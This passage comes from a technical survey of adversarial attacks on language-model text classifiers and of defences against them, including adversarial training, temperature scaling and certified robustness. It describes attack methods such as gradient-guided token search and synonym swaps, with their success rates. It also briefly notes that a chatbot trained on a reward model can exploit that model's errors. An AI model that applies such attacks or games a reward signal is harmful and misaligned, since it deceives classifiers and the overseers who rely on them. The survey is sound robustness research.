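where π_ij is the probability of token j at position i. If "film" has a probability of 0.9 and "movie" 0.1, the vector is nine-tenths "film" and one-tenth "movie". The attacker can now change the probabilities gradually and follow the gradient, as in an attack on an image.

The risk is that a mixture may fool the model when no real word does. The attack therefore computes the probabilities with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

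π_ij = exp((Θ_ij + r_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + r_iv)/T).

Θ_ij is the score that the attack adjusts, r_ij is random noise, and T is a temperature. When T is low, almost all the probability falls on one token, so the mixtures stay close to real text. The noise changes which token gets most of the probability, so the attack has to find scores that work for many samples.

The attack minimizes a quantity with three parts: how strongly the model still favors the correct label, how improbable the text is under a language model, and how far the text's BERTScore similarity to the original falls below 1. Most word-replacement attacks use measures like the last two only to reject candidates afterwards, but this one includes them in the gradient at every step. After 100 steps, it samples actual texts from the probabilities and tests up to 100 of them on the model.

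The tokenizer may split the attack's text into different tokens from the ones the attack selected. For example, the attack might select "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens, and they measured accuracy after tokenizing the text again.

The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on news stories from 95.1% to 2.5% and on long film reviews from 93.0% to 3.0%. However, some of the predictions counted as errors may have been correct. In an example from an entailment task, the first sentence said that pesticide levels should not exceed the official limits "where available". The attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value" in the second sentence. The original contradicted the first sentence, but the new version could well follow from it, as the model predicted.

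*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies the Gumbel-softmax to pieces of words and penalizes changes in appearance and length.

### Attacks that transfer between models

A white-box attack is more useful if it also works on models whose parameters the attacker can't read. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler's altered reviews rarely fooled a second model. Guo and colleagues had much more success when they optimized their attack on a classifier based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and tried the resulting texts on BERT. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8% on news stories and 8.5% on long film reviews. The same method reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on the film reviews from 95.2% to 17.4%.

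These tests aren't directly comparable because Jin and colleagues tried one finished text per review, while Guo and colleagues drew up to 1,000 texts from the probabilities and stopped at the first error. If each text had an independent 2% chance of fooling the second model, at least one of 100 would succeed 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues' attack needed only labels and took about 110 queries on average in these two tests on BERT, but a service that blocks repeated attempts could stop much of it.

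Wallace and colleagues' triggers work without any queries. The "new york" trigger succeeded on 46.7% of questions against the original model, but on 5.9% against a version with different embeddings. A new trigger optimized on two copies of the original model succeeded slightly less often on that model (42.9%) but more often on the other version (30.7%). Using two copies probably prevented the search from exploiting quirks of a single one.

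The entailment triggers transferred almost perfectly, even to a model left out of the search. All three models were trained on SNLI, so they could have learned the same association between "nobody" and contradiction. These attacks may therefore depend on access to the target model's training data or something close to it, which is easy to get from a public benchmark but harder to get when a company keeps its data private.

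### Recurrent networks, encoders and larger language models

Newer designs are more accurate on most tasks, but they aren't consistently harder to fool. Pruthi and colleagues' one-letter attack reduced BERT's accuracy more than that of a word-level LSTM. Alajmi and colleagues cite a test in Arabic with a similar result. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network and an LSTM by almost 5%, and that of AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, by 26.93%.

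*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with between 110 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The models had to recognize hate speech, political bias and gender bias, with 1,000 test texts for each task. The attacks were TextFooler and A2T, which needs less computation and ranks words by their gradients.

Averaged over the three tasks, attacks on the fully fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 succeeded 41% to 49% of the time. Neither encoders such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of each token, nor models such as GPT-2, which use only the words before it, had a clear advantage. The three largest models did no better, with average attack success rates of 50% for Phi-2 and GPT-2 XL and 56% for Gemma 2B. However, Turbal and colleagues trained these three with LoRA, which freezes the original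 parameters and trains a small number of new ones, so size may not be the reason they did no better.

TextFooler, an old attack, often changes the meaning of the input, so some of the "errors" in this comparison may be reasonable answers. The rate of such cases could differ between models.

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report far larger differences. TextFooler succeeded 93.75% of the time against BERT but 0% of the time against Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow written instructions. BERT-Attack had a 0% success rate against RoBERTa. The paper describes Flan-T5 and RoBERTa as remarkably resilient.

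The figures are too weak to show that RoBERTa resists the attack. The test of RoBERTa used 20 texts, and the model classified only seven correctly before the attack, so the 0% success rate means that seven attacks failed. If the true success rate were 35%, seven failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. The paper also gives RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack as 35% in one table and 20% in another. BERT's clean accuracy was 48% on a task with two labels, which is no better than guessing and suggests a problem with the model or the set-up. A classifier that gave every text the same label would resist every attack, so a 0% success rate means little when clean accuracy is this low. Guo and colleagues' results for RoBERTa, on 1,000 texts per task, are much stronger evidence that it is vulnerable.

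Although the attacker has to make the 240 queries per text, Gidatkar and colleagues also treat them as a drawback of RoBERTa's defences.

Little evidence shows whether prompting a general model is safer than fine-tuning a classifier. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a news story without training on the task, by choosing the topic whose description has the embedding most similar to the story's. Its accuracy was only 44.5% when an attacker could change one character. A fair comparison would prompt and fine-tune the same underlying model, with the same attack and similar accuracy on unaltered text. Unlike most fine-tuned classifiers, a prompted model may also follow instructions hidden in the text it classifies.

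### Pretraining and further training

Developers often train a model on one large dataset before fine-tuning it on a smaller one for their target task. Turbal and colleagues tested whether the first step affects robustness. They trained each model on 12,000 texts from one bias task, then on 600 texts from another, and compared it with a model trained only on the 600 texts.

The extra training often raised accuracy, but it usually made the attacks more successful too. On gender bias, GPT-2's clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, while the attack success rate rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. The success rate rose in every training sequence for the smaller RoBERTa model, in 91.7% of sequences for the smaller BERT model, and in only 41.7% for Phi-2.

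Turbal and colleagues conclude that the extra training raises the attack success rate less for larger models within a family. The averages mostly support this. The relative increase was about 14% for BERT and 3% for BERT-large, but 12% for GPT-2 and 13% for GPT-2 medium. One large exception is political bias, where the success rate against RoBERTa-large rose from 35.5% to 47.4%, the biggest relative increase in the study. With 1,000 test texts, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, but a rise of nearly 12 points is too big for that.

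We don't know why the extra training does this. The model may learn shortcuts from the first dataset, such as relying on a few words common in hate speech, which an attacker can then replace. Turbal and colleagues mention shortcuts as one possibility but did not test for them.

### Arabic models

Most of this research uses English, but some weaknesses depend on the writing system. Written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, which writers can add as small marks called diacritics. Several letters differ only in the number or position of their dots. Spoken dialects vary widely, and people writing in them spell words differently.

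Alajmi and colleagues used about 1,080 test tweets to attack five BERT-type models that classify tweets as positive or negative. Three of the models (AraBERT, MARBERT and CaMeLBERT) were trained mainly on Arabic, while mBERT and XLM-T were trained on many languages. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Attack | AraBERT | MARBERT | CaMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99% | 95% | 87% | 94% |
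| Added diacritics | 2% | 94% | 15% | 45% | 65% |
| Similar-looking letters | 0% | 86% | 17% | 48% | 73% |
| Dialect spellings | 91% | 97% | 64% | 65% | 80% |
| Words proposed by AraBERT | 81% | 60% | 70.7% | 47.8% | 50% |
| Changed conjunctions | 36% | 97.5% | 73.5% | 83% | 55% |
| Paraphrase | 14% | 14% | 22% | 28% | 11% |

No model was the most robust to every attack. MARBERT did best against all three character-level attacks, but lost 39 points when the attack replaced influential words. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT benefited from pretraining on tweets, which include dialects, mixed scripts and irregular spelling. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their tokenizers and vocabularies, and nobody has tested these factors separately. XLM-T was also trained on tweets and was second best against diacritics and similar-looking letters, which fits the explanation.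 However, CaMeLBERT's training data also included dialects, and it lost the most accuracy to dialect spellings.

A program could remove the added diacritics before the model reads the text. The original tweets had none, so this wouldn't affect clean accuracy here. The 2% for AraBERT therefore applies to a system without this simple cleaning step.

Paraphrasing looks like the most damaging attack, but the figures are hard to interpret. A summarizer produced one set of paraphrases for all five models, so the attack didn't search for each model's weaknesses. If the paraphrases had lost all their sentiment, the models should still have been right about half the time. Their accuracy was 11% to 28%, which suggests either that the paraphrases often reversed the sentiment or that the selection of examples favoured failures. In the example given, the summarizer shortened a sentence about a friend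 "who comforts you" in hard times to little more than "the friend in hard times". Alajmi and colleagues checked the meaning with automatic similarity scores, which can miss such omissions.

### Model size and the cost of an attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size over a much wider range. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion as classifiers, using 20,000 training examples for each model. The six tasks included recognizing spam, judging film reviews and deciding which of two words is longer.

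The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. Like the trigger search, it uses gradients to shortlist single-token changes, runs the model on them and keeps the best. The original words stay in place, so the correct label rarely changes. For two tasks the design guarantees that the label stays correct, and for the others the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Larger models were often harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference to how well models resisted the attack. Among Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were harder to fool on film reviews but not on spam.

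The effect of running an attack for longer was more predictable: in nearly every case, the success rate rose smoothly. Each step of an attack also takes more compute against a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model. An attack can therefore take more compute in total against a large model, even if it needs the same number of steps.

Howe and colleagues then gave the models adversarial training with GCG and asked who gains more from additional computing power. Let D be the compute spent on this training and A the compute that an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts. On a graph with logarithmic axes, their results for spam follow roughly straight lines, which means that

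A ≈ c · D^s.

The slope s was below 1 for every model size, so if attacker and defender both increase their compute by the same factor while the model's size stays fixed, the attacker gains more. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would increase the compute an attacker needs by only 41%, and an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often.

A defender who can also use a larger model does better, because the same amount of adversarial training then forces the attacker to use more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but no model they tested was large enough to show it. The comparison also leaves out that the defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for every text, which favours the defender. However, the attacker can change methods. After training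 on attacks at the end of a text, no model, whatever its size, could reliably resist an attack at the start.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses Howe and colleagues' data on Pythia and spam. It calculates how much compute a defender needs, including the compute used to find adversarial examples, to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% and keep it there at the next check. Clean accuracy also had to stay within two points of its original value. The required compute grew more slowly than model size, with an exponent between 0.55 and 0.66 when the analysis left out one size at a time. Defending a model ten times as large would therefore take about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much compute. All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining the larger model takes about ten times as much compute, and defence makes up a smaller share of the total.

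This result supports Howe and colleagues' view that size makes adversarial training more worthwhile, but it uses their data, so it isn't an independent replication. The result also depends on training against a strong attack. When the training used random tokens instead of GCG, no model reached the 10% target.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that size has limited benefits in chat models. GCG needed much more compute against larger Qwen2.5 models, but size gave little protection against attacks that need little compute.

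### Longer reasoning

Many recent language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. The extra steps might help a classifier notice that a strange phrase at the end of a review is irrelevant. Howe and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) that suggests more computation at this stage can reliably improve robustness.

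*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that the benefit of extra computation depends on the model and the attack. It tested models that take both images and text, with attacks that alter the image. Against a strong attack, extra computation gave little protection to a model that had received only light adversarial training. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 levels, rather than 64, the same model benefited clearly, and even models without adversarial training improved. The paper's explanation is that reasoning helps more when the attacked input still resembles the data the model learned from.

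If this also applies to text, reasoning should help more against a few synonym swaps than against a string of random-looking tokens. But changing a word is very different from changing a pixel, and the experiments don't cover text classifiers. A test would have to give the same classifier different amounts of reasoning and run a new attack against each version, because an attack designed for short answers may fail against long ones for reasons unrelated to robustness.

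## Data augmentation and adversarial training

A developer can try to make a classifier more robust by adding altered texts to its training data. Goyal and colleagues treat data augmentation as a type of adversarial training, but what a model learns from the added texts depends on how the developer finds them and which labels they have.

Ordinary augmentation changes texts at random or by a fixed rule and keeps their labels. A program might swap words for synonyms or use back-translation, such as translating a review into German and back to get a paraphrase. SSMBA corrupts some of the words and has a masked language model reconstruct the text. A model trained on these examples learns that typical rewordings don't affect the label.

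Counterfactual augmentation edits an example to change its label. For instance, an editor turns "The acting is superb" into "The acting is dreadful" and relabels it negative. Since the rest of the text is identical, the model can tell the two apart only by the word that conveys the sentiment. Such examples could also weaken accidental associations, like the one Wallace and colleagues found between "nobody" and contradiction. A developer could add pairs in which "Nobody is in the street" follows from a description of an empty street. However, these examples teach a model when to change its answer, while a synonym attack exploits word changes that should not affect the answer.

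Adversarial training uses texts that an attack found by searching for errors in the model being trained. The labels stay the same, as in ordinary augmentation, but each new text is one the model currently gets wrong.

Random edits rarely find the word replacements that cause a model to make mistakes. A 20-word review with ten synonyms for each word has 200 possible single-word replacements. If only one of them causes an error, ten copies with one random replacement each have about a 5% chance of including it, while an attack that tries all 200 is certain to find it. If the error requires two particular replacements together, there are 19,000 pairs to search.

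*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) compares adversarial training of BERT with two data augmentation methods, back-translation and SSMBA, adding about the same number of new texts each time. With ordinary training, the paper's attack succeeded on 42.9% of long film reviews. Back-translation reduced this to 33.1%, SSMBA to 29.5% and adversarial training to 12.7%. On one-sentence reviews, the rates were 20.9% with ordinary training, 19.2% with back-translation, 21.1% with SSMBA and 13.2% with adversarial training. Adversarial training had an advantage in this comparison because the test used the same attack as the training.

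Training on random changes can be enough to defend against some attacks, such as the tokenization attack that Steger and colleagues studied, perhaps because the model only has to learn one general rule, that the pieces spell the same word however it is split. No such rule covers synonyms, so learning that "film" and "movie" are interchangeable does little to teach a model about "hardly" and "barely".

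### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss L low even on the worst allowed version of each text:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y)].

The inner step, the maximum, is the attacker's search through S(x), the search space. The outer step is ordinary training on whatever the search finds. Random augmentation replaces the maximum with an average, which can hide a version that the model gets wrong. If the loss is 0.1 on 199 versions of a review and 3 on the last one, the average is only 0.11, so correcting the error would barely reduce the training loss.

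A few gradient steps give a good approximation to the maximum for images, but an attack on text has to search through discrete replacements. In Yoo and Qi's test, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews. At that speed, one pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take four days. The model also changes with every update, so the worst-case replacements found earlier may no longer be the worst. The sentence encoder that TextFooler uses to compare meanings can also take up 9 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processor that trains the model.

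### Perturbing the embeddings

One way to avoid the search is to leave the words alone and add a small vector δ to their embeddings e(x). The inner step becomes

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e(x) + δ, y),

which a program can approximate with gradients, as it would for an image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a small random δ and repeats

δ ← Π(δ + η · g/‖g‖),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, η is the step size, and Π shortens δ to length ε if it has become longer. The model then trains on the perturbed embeddings.

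PGD computes gradients for the model's parameters only after the last step. FreeLB (2020) computes them at every step and updates the parameters with their average, so no computation is wasted. TAVAT (2021) limits the perturbation separately for each token and starts from earlier perturbations of the same token. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) moves the perturbation to the attention weights.

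These methods take less computation than searching through words, but the perturbations may not resemble anything an attacker can write. In the invented example from the previous section, "movie" was 0.22 away from "film", "picture" 0.41 and "flick" 1.41. If ε is 0.5, training covers "movie" and "picture" but not "flick". It also covers all the other points within 0.5 of "film", almost none of which are words.

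The usual settings may also make the perturbations too small. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) used five steps of size 0.03 from a starting length of 0.05, with ε set to 1. If each step has exactly that length, δ can't grow beyond 0.2, so the limit of 1 never applies. A length of 0.2 is probably less than the distance between most synonyms in BERT.

### Mixtures of synonyms

ASCC and DNE, both from 2021, choose a region that fits the words better. If s₁ to s_k are a word and its synonyms, the model trains on mixtures of their embeddings:

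ê = Σ wⱼ · e(sⱼ), where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ wⱼ = 1.

The set of all such mixtures is called the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the synonyms. For "film", "movie" and "picture" in the example, it is a triangle. The hull extends as far as the most distant synonym but not at all in directions where no synonym lies.

ASCC uses gradients to find the weights that raise the loss most, and penalizes weights spread over many words so that the mixture stays close to a real word. DNE samples the weights at random and adjusts the mixture with gradients. At inference, DNE also averages its predictions over several randomly altered copies of the input, which adds computation.

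The defender has to know which synonyms the attacker will use. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, tested DNE on BERT with six datasets. On SST-2, which consists of one-sentence film reviews, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.32% to 10.94%. But TextBugger can also misspell words, and misspellings lie outside the hull. Under TextBugger, the model with DNE was less accurate than the undefended model on five of the six datasets. DNE also reduced clean accuracy more than any other defence they tested, from 92.09% to 86.72% on SST-2 and from 84.40% to 73.04% on MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases.

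### A cheaper attack for training

Yoo and Qi kept real words and made the search faster. Their attack, A2T, differs from TextFooler in two ways. Instead of deleting words one at a time to rank them, it computes every word's importance at once from the gradient of the loss,

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₑᵢ L(θ, x, y)‖₁,

which adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries for word i. This change roughly halved TextFooler's running time, to 8,760 seconds per 1,000 reviews. A2T also compares sentences with a version of DistilBERT, which needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's encoder. With both changes, the time fell to 5,988 seconds.

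The model first trains for one epoch (a full pass through the data) on ordinary texts. Before each of the next three epochs, the program attacks the current model until it has enough adversarial examples to equal 20% of the training set. It then trains on the original and altered texts together, minimizing

L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, x′, y),

with α = 1. For the long film reviews, 4,000 attacks take a little under seven hours, plus extra attempts to replace those that fail. Attacking more than 20% of the reviews did not make the model more robust.

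The table gives success rates against BERT with ordinary training and, after the arrow, with A2T training.

| Attack | Long film reviews | One-sentence film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
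| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Yoo and Qi emphasize that training lowered the success of nearly every attack, including those that take their synonyms from other databases, but outside the long film reviews most of the changes in the last four rows are small. Each rate comes from 1,000 texts, so differences of one or two points could be chance. TextFooler still succeeded on over 90% of the one-sentence reviews, although it uses the same kind of word vectors as A2T. Its looser limits on similarity probably allowed many replacements that A2T would have rejected and that the model had never seen.

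A second test shows how easy it is to overestimate the benefit of this kind of training. The retrained BERT correctly classified 94.0% of 1,000 altered long reviews that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler searched for new alterations to fool the retrained model, it succeeded 66.0% of the time.

A2T training changed clean accuracy only slightly. Accuracy rose in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% for BERT on long film reviews, and fell for both models on SNLI.

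### Training on texts that have changed their meaning

Yoo and Qi also trained models with a variant of A2T that takes replacements from a masked language model. This variant lowered clean accuracy in all eight combinations, with the largest loss on SNLI, where RoBERTa fell from 91.56% to 88.56%. Masked language models can propose antonyms. If the attack replaces "love" with "hate" and training keeps the positive label, the model learns from a counterfactual example with the wrong label.

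Morris and colleagues had tested the effect of invalid examples more directly a year earlier. They ran TextFooler and their stricter version, TFAdjusted, on 9,595 one-sentence film reviews. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted 825. They added each set to the original training data and fine-tuned BERT with five random starts. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

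This result fits the explanation that wrong labels cause the harm, but TextFooler also contributed nine times as many examples. Separating the two causes would require training on 825 examples from each attack.

When Morris and colleagues attacked the retrained BERT models, they found that neither set of adversarial examples had made them significantly more robust. Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's examples helped, whereas Alzantot and colleagues had found no benefit from training on examples from their own attack. Robustness varied widely between random starts, and even between epochs of the same run. Morris and colleagues suggest that this explains the disagreement, since a researcher who trained one model of each kind could see an improvement by luck.

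Morris and colleagues generated their examples once, by attacking a model they had already trained, whereas A2T attacks the current model before each epoch. The results for one-sentence reviews still agree fairly well, since A2T training reduced TextFooler's success on those reviews by only one point.

Adding more examples of the same kind has limited value. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on one to four adversarial versions of each SST-2 training review. Robustness improved at first but levelled off at about three or four versions per review.

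### Making the model less certain

Other methods make the model less certain of its answers by changing the training objective, which requires no altered texts. The theory is that overconfident models are easier to push into confident errors.

Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of a probability of 1 for the correct label, the model aims for

1 − β + β/K,

and for β/K on each of the others, where K is the number of labels. With two labels and β = 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. An adversarial variant distributes the spare probability in the way that raises the loss most.

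Flooding stops the training loss from falling far below a chosen level b by replacing L with

|L − b| + b.

When L drops below b, the direction of training reverses and the loss rises again. Flooding-X applies this idea to defending text models.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores z by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If there are two labels and the correct one scores 5 higher, its probability is 99.3% at temperature T = 1 but 62.2% at T = 10. Training at the higher temperature therefore continues to adjust the model on examples it already classifies correctly, which pushes the scores further apart. Such methods alter the confidence scores that attacks such as TextFooler use to guide their search, so part of any measured improvement may come from hindering the search rather than from making the model more robust.

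### Wang and Lin's benchmark

In January 2025 Wang and Lin compared their own defence with seven existing ones. They trained BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) and BGE-M3, a model designed to produce embeddings, and attacked them with TextFooler and TextBugger. The six datasets covered film reviews, paraphrases, entailment and common-sense questions. Wang and Lin used each test set in full, or the validation set where the test answers were not public, whereas many earlier studies had attacked only a sample of the test texts.

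The evaluation excludes ASCC and DNE because they rely on knowing which synonyms an attacker will choose, and a real defender doesn't know this. It also excludes large language models. In preliminary tests, models such as the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 were less accurate on unaltered text than the much smaller BERT, so their robustness would have been hard to interpret.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST-2. The last column gives training time relative to ordinary training. Wang and Lin measured these times on RoBERTa.

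| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% | 1 |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 89.84% | 11.64% | 30.37% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% | 1.2 |
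| Temperature scaling | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% | 1.1 |
| Variable temperature (TTSO++) | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% | 1.1 |

PGD made training take six times as long and raised accuracy under TextFooler by about two points. On another set of film reviews, it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 5.35%. Perturbing the embeddings seems to help ordinary accuracy more than accuracy under attack, and all three methods of this kind improved ordinary accuracy on SST-2.

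Temperature scaling did far better with almost no extra computation. On SST-2, DeBERTa with a variable temperature kept 56.07% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 8.57% after ordinary training. The gains were smaller where undefended models already did fairly well. On SciTail, an entailment test, the same method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 44.45% to 54.47%, and on questions about social situations it raised RoBERTa's from 57.98% to 63.01%.

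The variable temperature is Wang and Lin's own contribution. They set

T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is. One passage of their paper says that uncertain predictions should get a lower temperature, but the formula gives them a higher one, as does the later discussion. With two labels, the entropy (measured with natural logarithms) is at most 0.69, so T only varies between 10 and 10.35. It's hard to see why such a small change should matter. Yet the variable temperature beat the fixed one in all 24 comparisons on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, usually by one to three points.

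Small gaps between the other methods mean little. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested several of the same defences on BERT and SST-2 later that year, and Wang and Lin worked on both studies. Under TextFooler, PGD scored 12.63%, up from 8.73% in the earlier study, while Flooding-X fell from 11.64% to 4.12%, below ordinary training. The gain from temperature scaling is too large to be explained by this variation between studies, but it is unclear how much of it would survive an attack designed for models with unusual confidence scores.

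TextFooler's default settings allow many word replacements that change the meaning of the text. A model that correctly changes its answer in those cases loses accuracy under attack, so the ideal score is below 100% by an unknown amount.

### Removing the dominant direction

PURE, a defence by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, changes the model's last layer and then uses ordinary fine-tuning. In models such as BERT, the vectors of all the tokens in a text tend to share one strong direction. PURE removes this direction because the researchers suspect that it gives attackers an easy way to push a text across the border between two labels.

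Let X be the matrix whose rows are the final vectors of a text's tokens, and v₁ the unit vector along which those rows are largest overall, called the first principal component. PURE replaces X with

X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ.

Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes what the tokens have in common and keeps the difference between them. PURE then combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, using a form of attention with no trainable parameters.

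On SST-2, PURE raised BERT's accuracy from 6.32% to 30.37% under TextFooler and from 13.78% to 36.02% under PWWS. Clean accuracy fell from 92.09% to 90.88% on SST-2 and by 0 to 3.5 points on the other five datasets. On MRPC, DNE did better than PURE under TextFooler, with 21.97% accuracy compared with 17.22%, though its clean accuracy was much lower. The study did not include temperature scaling in this comparison. It used standard attacks at their default settings, which were not adapted to the defence.

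PURE helped much less with Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.66% to 9.06%, while accuracy under TextBugger and PWWS hardly changed. Removing the five strongest directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.73% but cut clean accuracy from 93.47% to 87.64%. Wang and colleagues think that the information an attacker exploits is spread over several directions in such models. If so, PURE may help little with the kind of model that developers now use most.

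### Training against several attacks at once

A model trained against one attack often remains vulnerable to others. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, for example, learned to resist harmful tokens at the end of a text but not at the start. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests this more systematically on models that score texts, including the retrievers and rerankers used in search and the reward models that rate a chatbot's replies during its training.

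For these models, an altered text x′ should not score higher than the original x. Most of the training methods in the study therefore add a penalty to the usual loss,

w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where s is the score and w sets the penalty's strength. There is no penalty if the score stays the same or falls. The table gives attack success rates for rerankers based on a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. In the first three attacks, an irrelevant passage has to reach first place. In the last, an unrelated sentence only has to raise a relevant passage's score.

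| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Masked-model replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 94.5% | 21.1% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on HotFlip attacks did not protect it against inserted sentences, and training it on inserted text made it slightly easier to attack by changing words. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores, which is close to ordinary augmentation, hardly helped. Combining simple edits, HotFlip, PGD and inserted text in training made the reranker robust to more kinds of attack than any single method did. Its average performance on search tasks was also slightly better than the ordinary reranker's (62.4 compared with 61.5).

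The success rates remain high partly because the attacks could take up to 512 steps, each with 256 candidates. HotFlip needed an average of 62 steps against the ordinary reranker and 151 against the combined one, a difference the success rates don't show. A defence like this makes an attack take more time and computation, which helps if a service limits queries but not if the attacker has a copy of the model.

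For a reward model, the attacker is the chatbot being trained with it, which learns to produce whatever scores well, including replies that exploit the reward model's errors. The researchers trained two chatbots from an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the first with an ordinary reward model and the second with one that had received combined training. A language-model judge preferred the second chatbot's replies in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's in 42.6%, with the rest ties. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the second chatbot also drifted less from the original Llama, which suggests that it found fewer errors to exploit.

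## Proofs that no allowed change alters the prediction

Testing a defence with an attack reveals only the errors that the attack finds, and there may be many more. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how many an attack can miss. They trained a small convolutional network on one-sentence film reviews, using the HotFlip attack for adversarial training, and allowed up to three characters to be replaced with those on neighbouring keys. The network classified 74.9% of the reviews correctly under a HotFlip attack. But when the researchers tried every allowed combination of typing errors, up to 1.4 million for a single review, it classified every version correctly for only 25.8% of the reviews. HotFlip missed, for example, the change from "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times".

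A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof that, for one text x, the model gives every text in the search space S(x) the same label as x. The proof doesn't cover other texts or other changes, so if S(x) comes from a table of synonyms, an attacker may still succeed with a misspelling or a synonym missing from the table. The certified prediction may also be wrong. If the table lets "hardly" become "just", a certified model gives both versions the same label even when they should have different ones.

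Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model labels correctly and for which a method can prove that no allowed change alters the label. It sets a lower limit on robust accuracy, the share of texts that the model gets right in every allowed version:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The first two can differ because a method may fail to find a proof for a text that is in fact safe.

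### Interval bound propagation

Longer texts have too many possible versions to try them all. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed each word of a long film review up to eight substitutes, and the median review had 10³¹ versions. Interval bound propagation avoids listing them by computing, layer by layer, a lowest and a highest possible value for every number inside the network.

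The calculation is simplest for a linear classifier, which adds up one weight per word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The table shows invented weights for "charming and funny but slow film", where "and" and "but" have no weight.

| Word | Weight | Allowed substitutes | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
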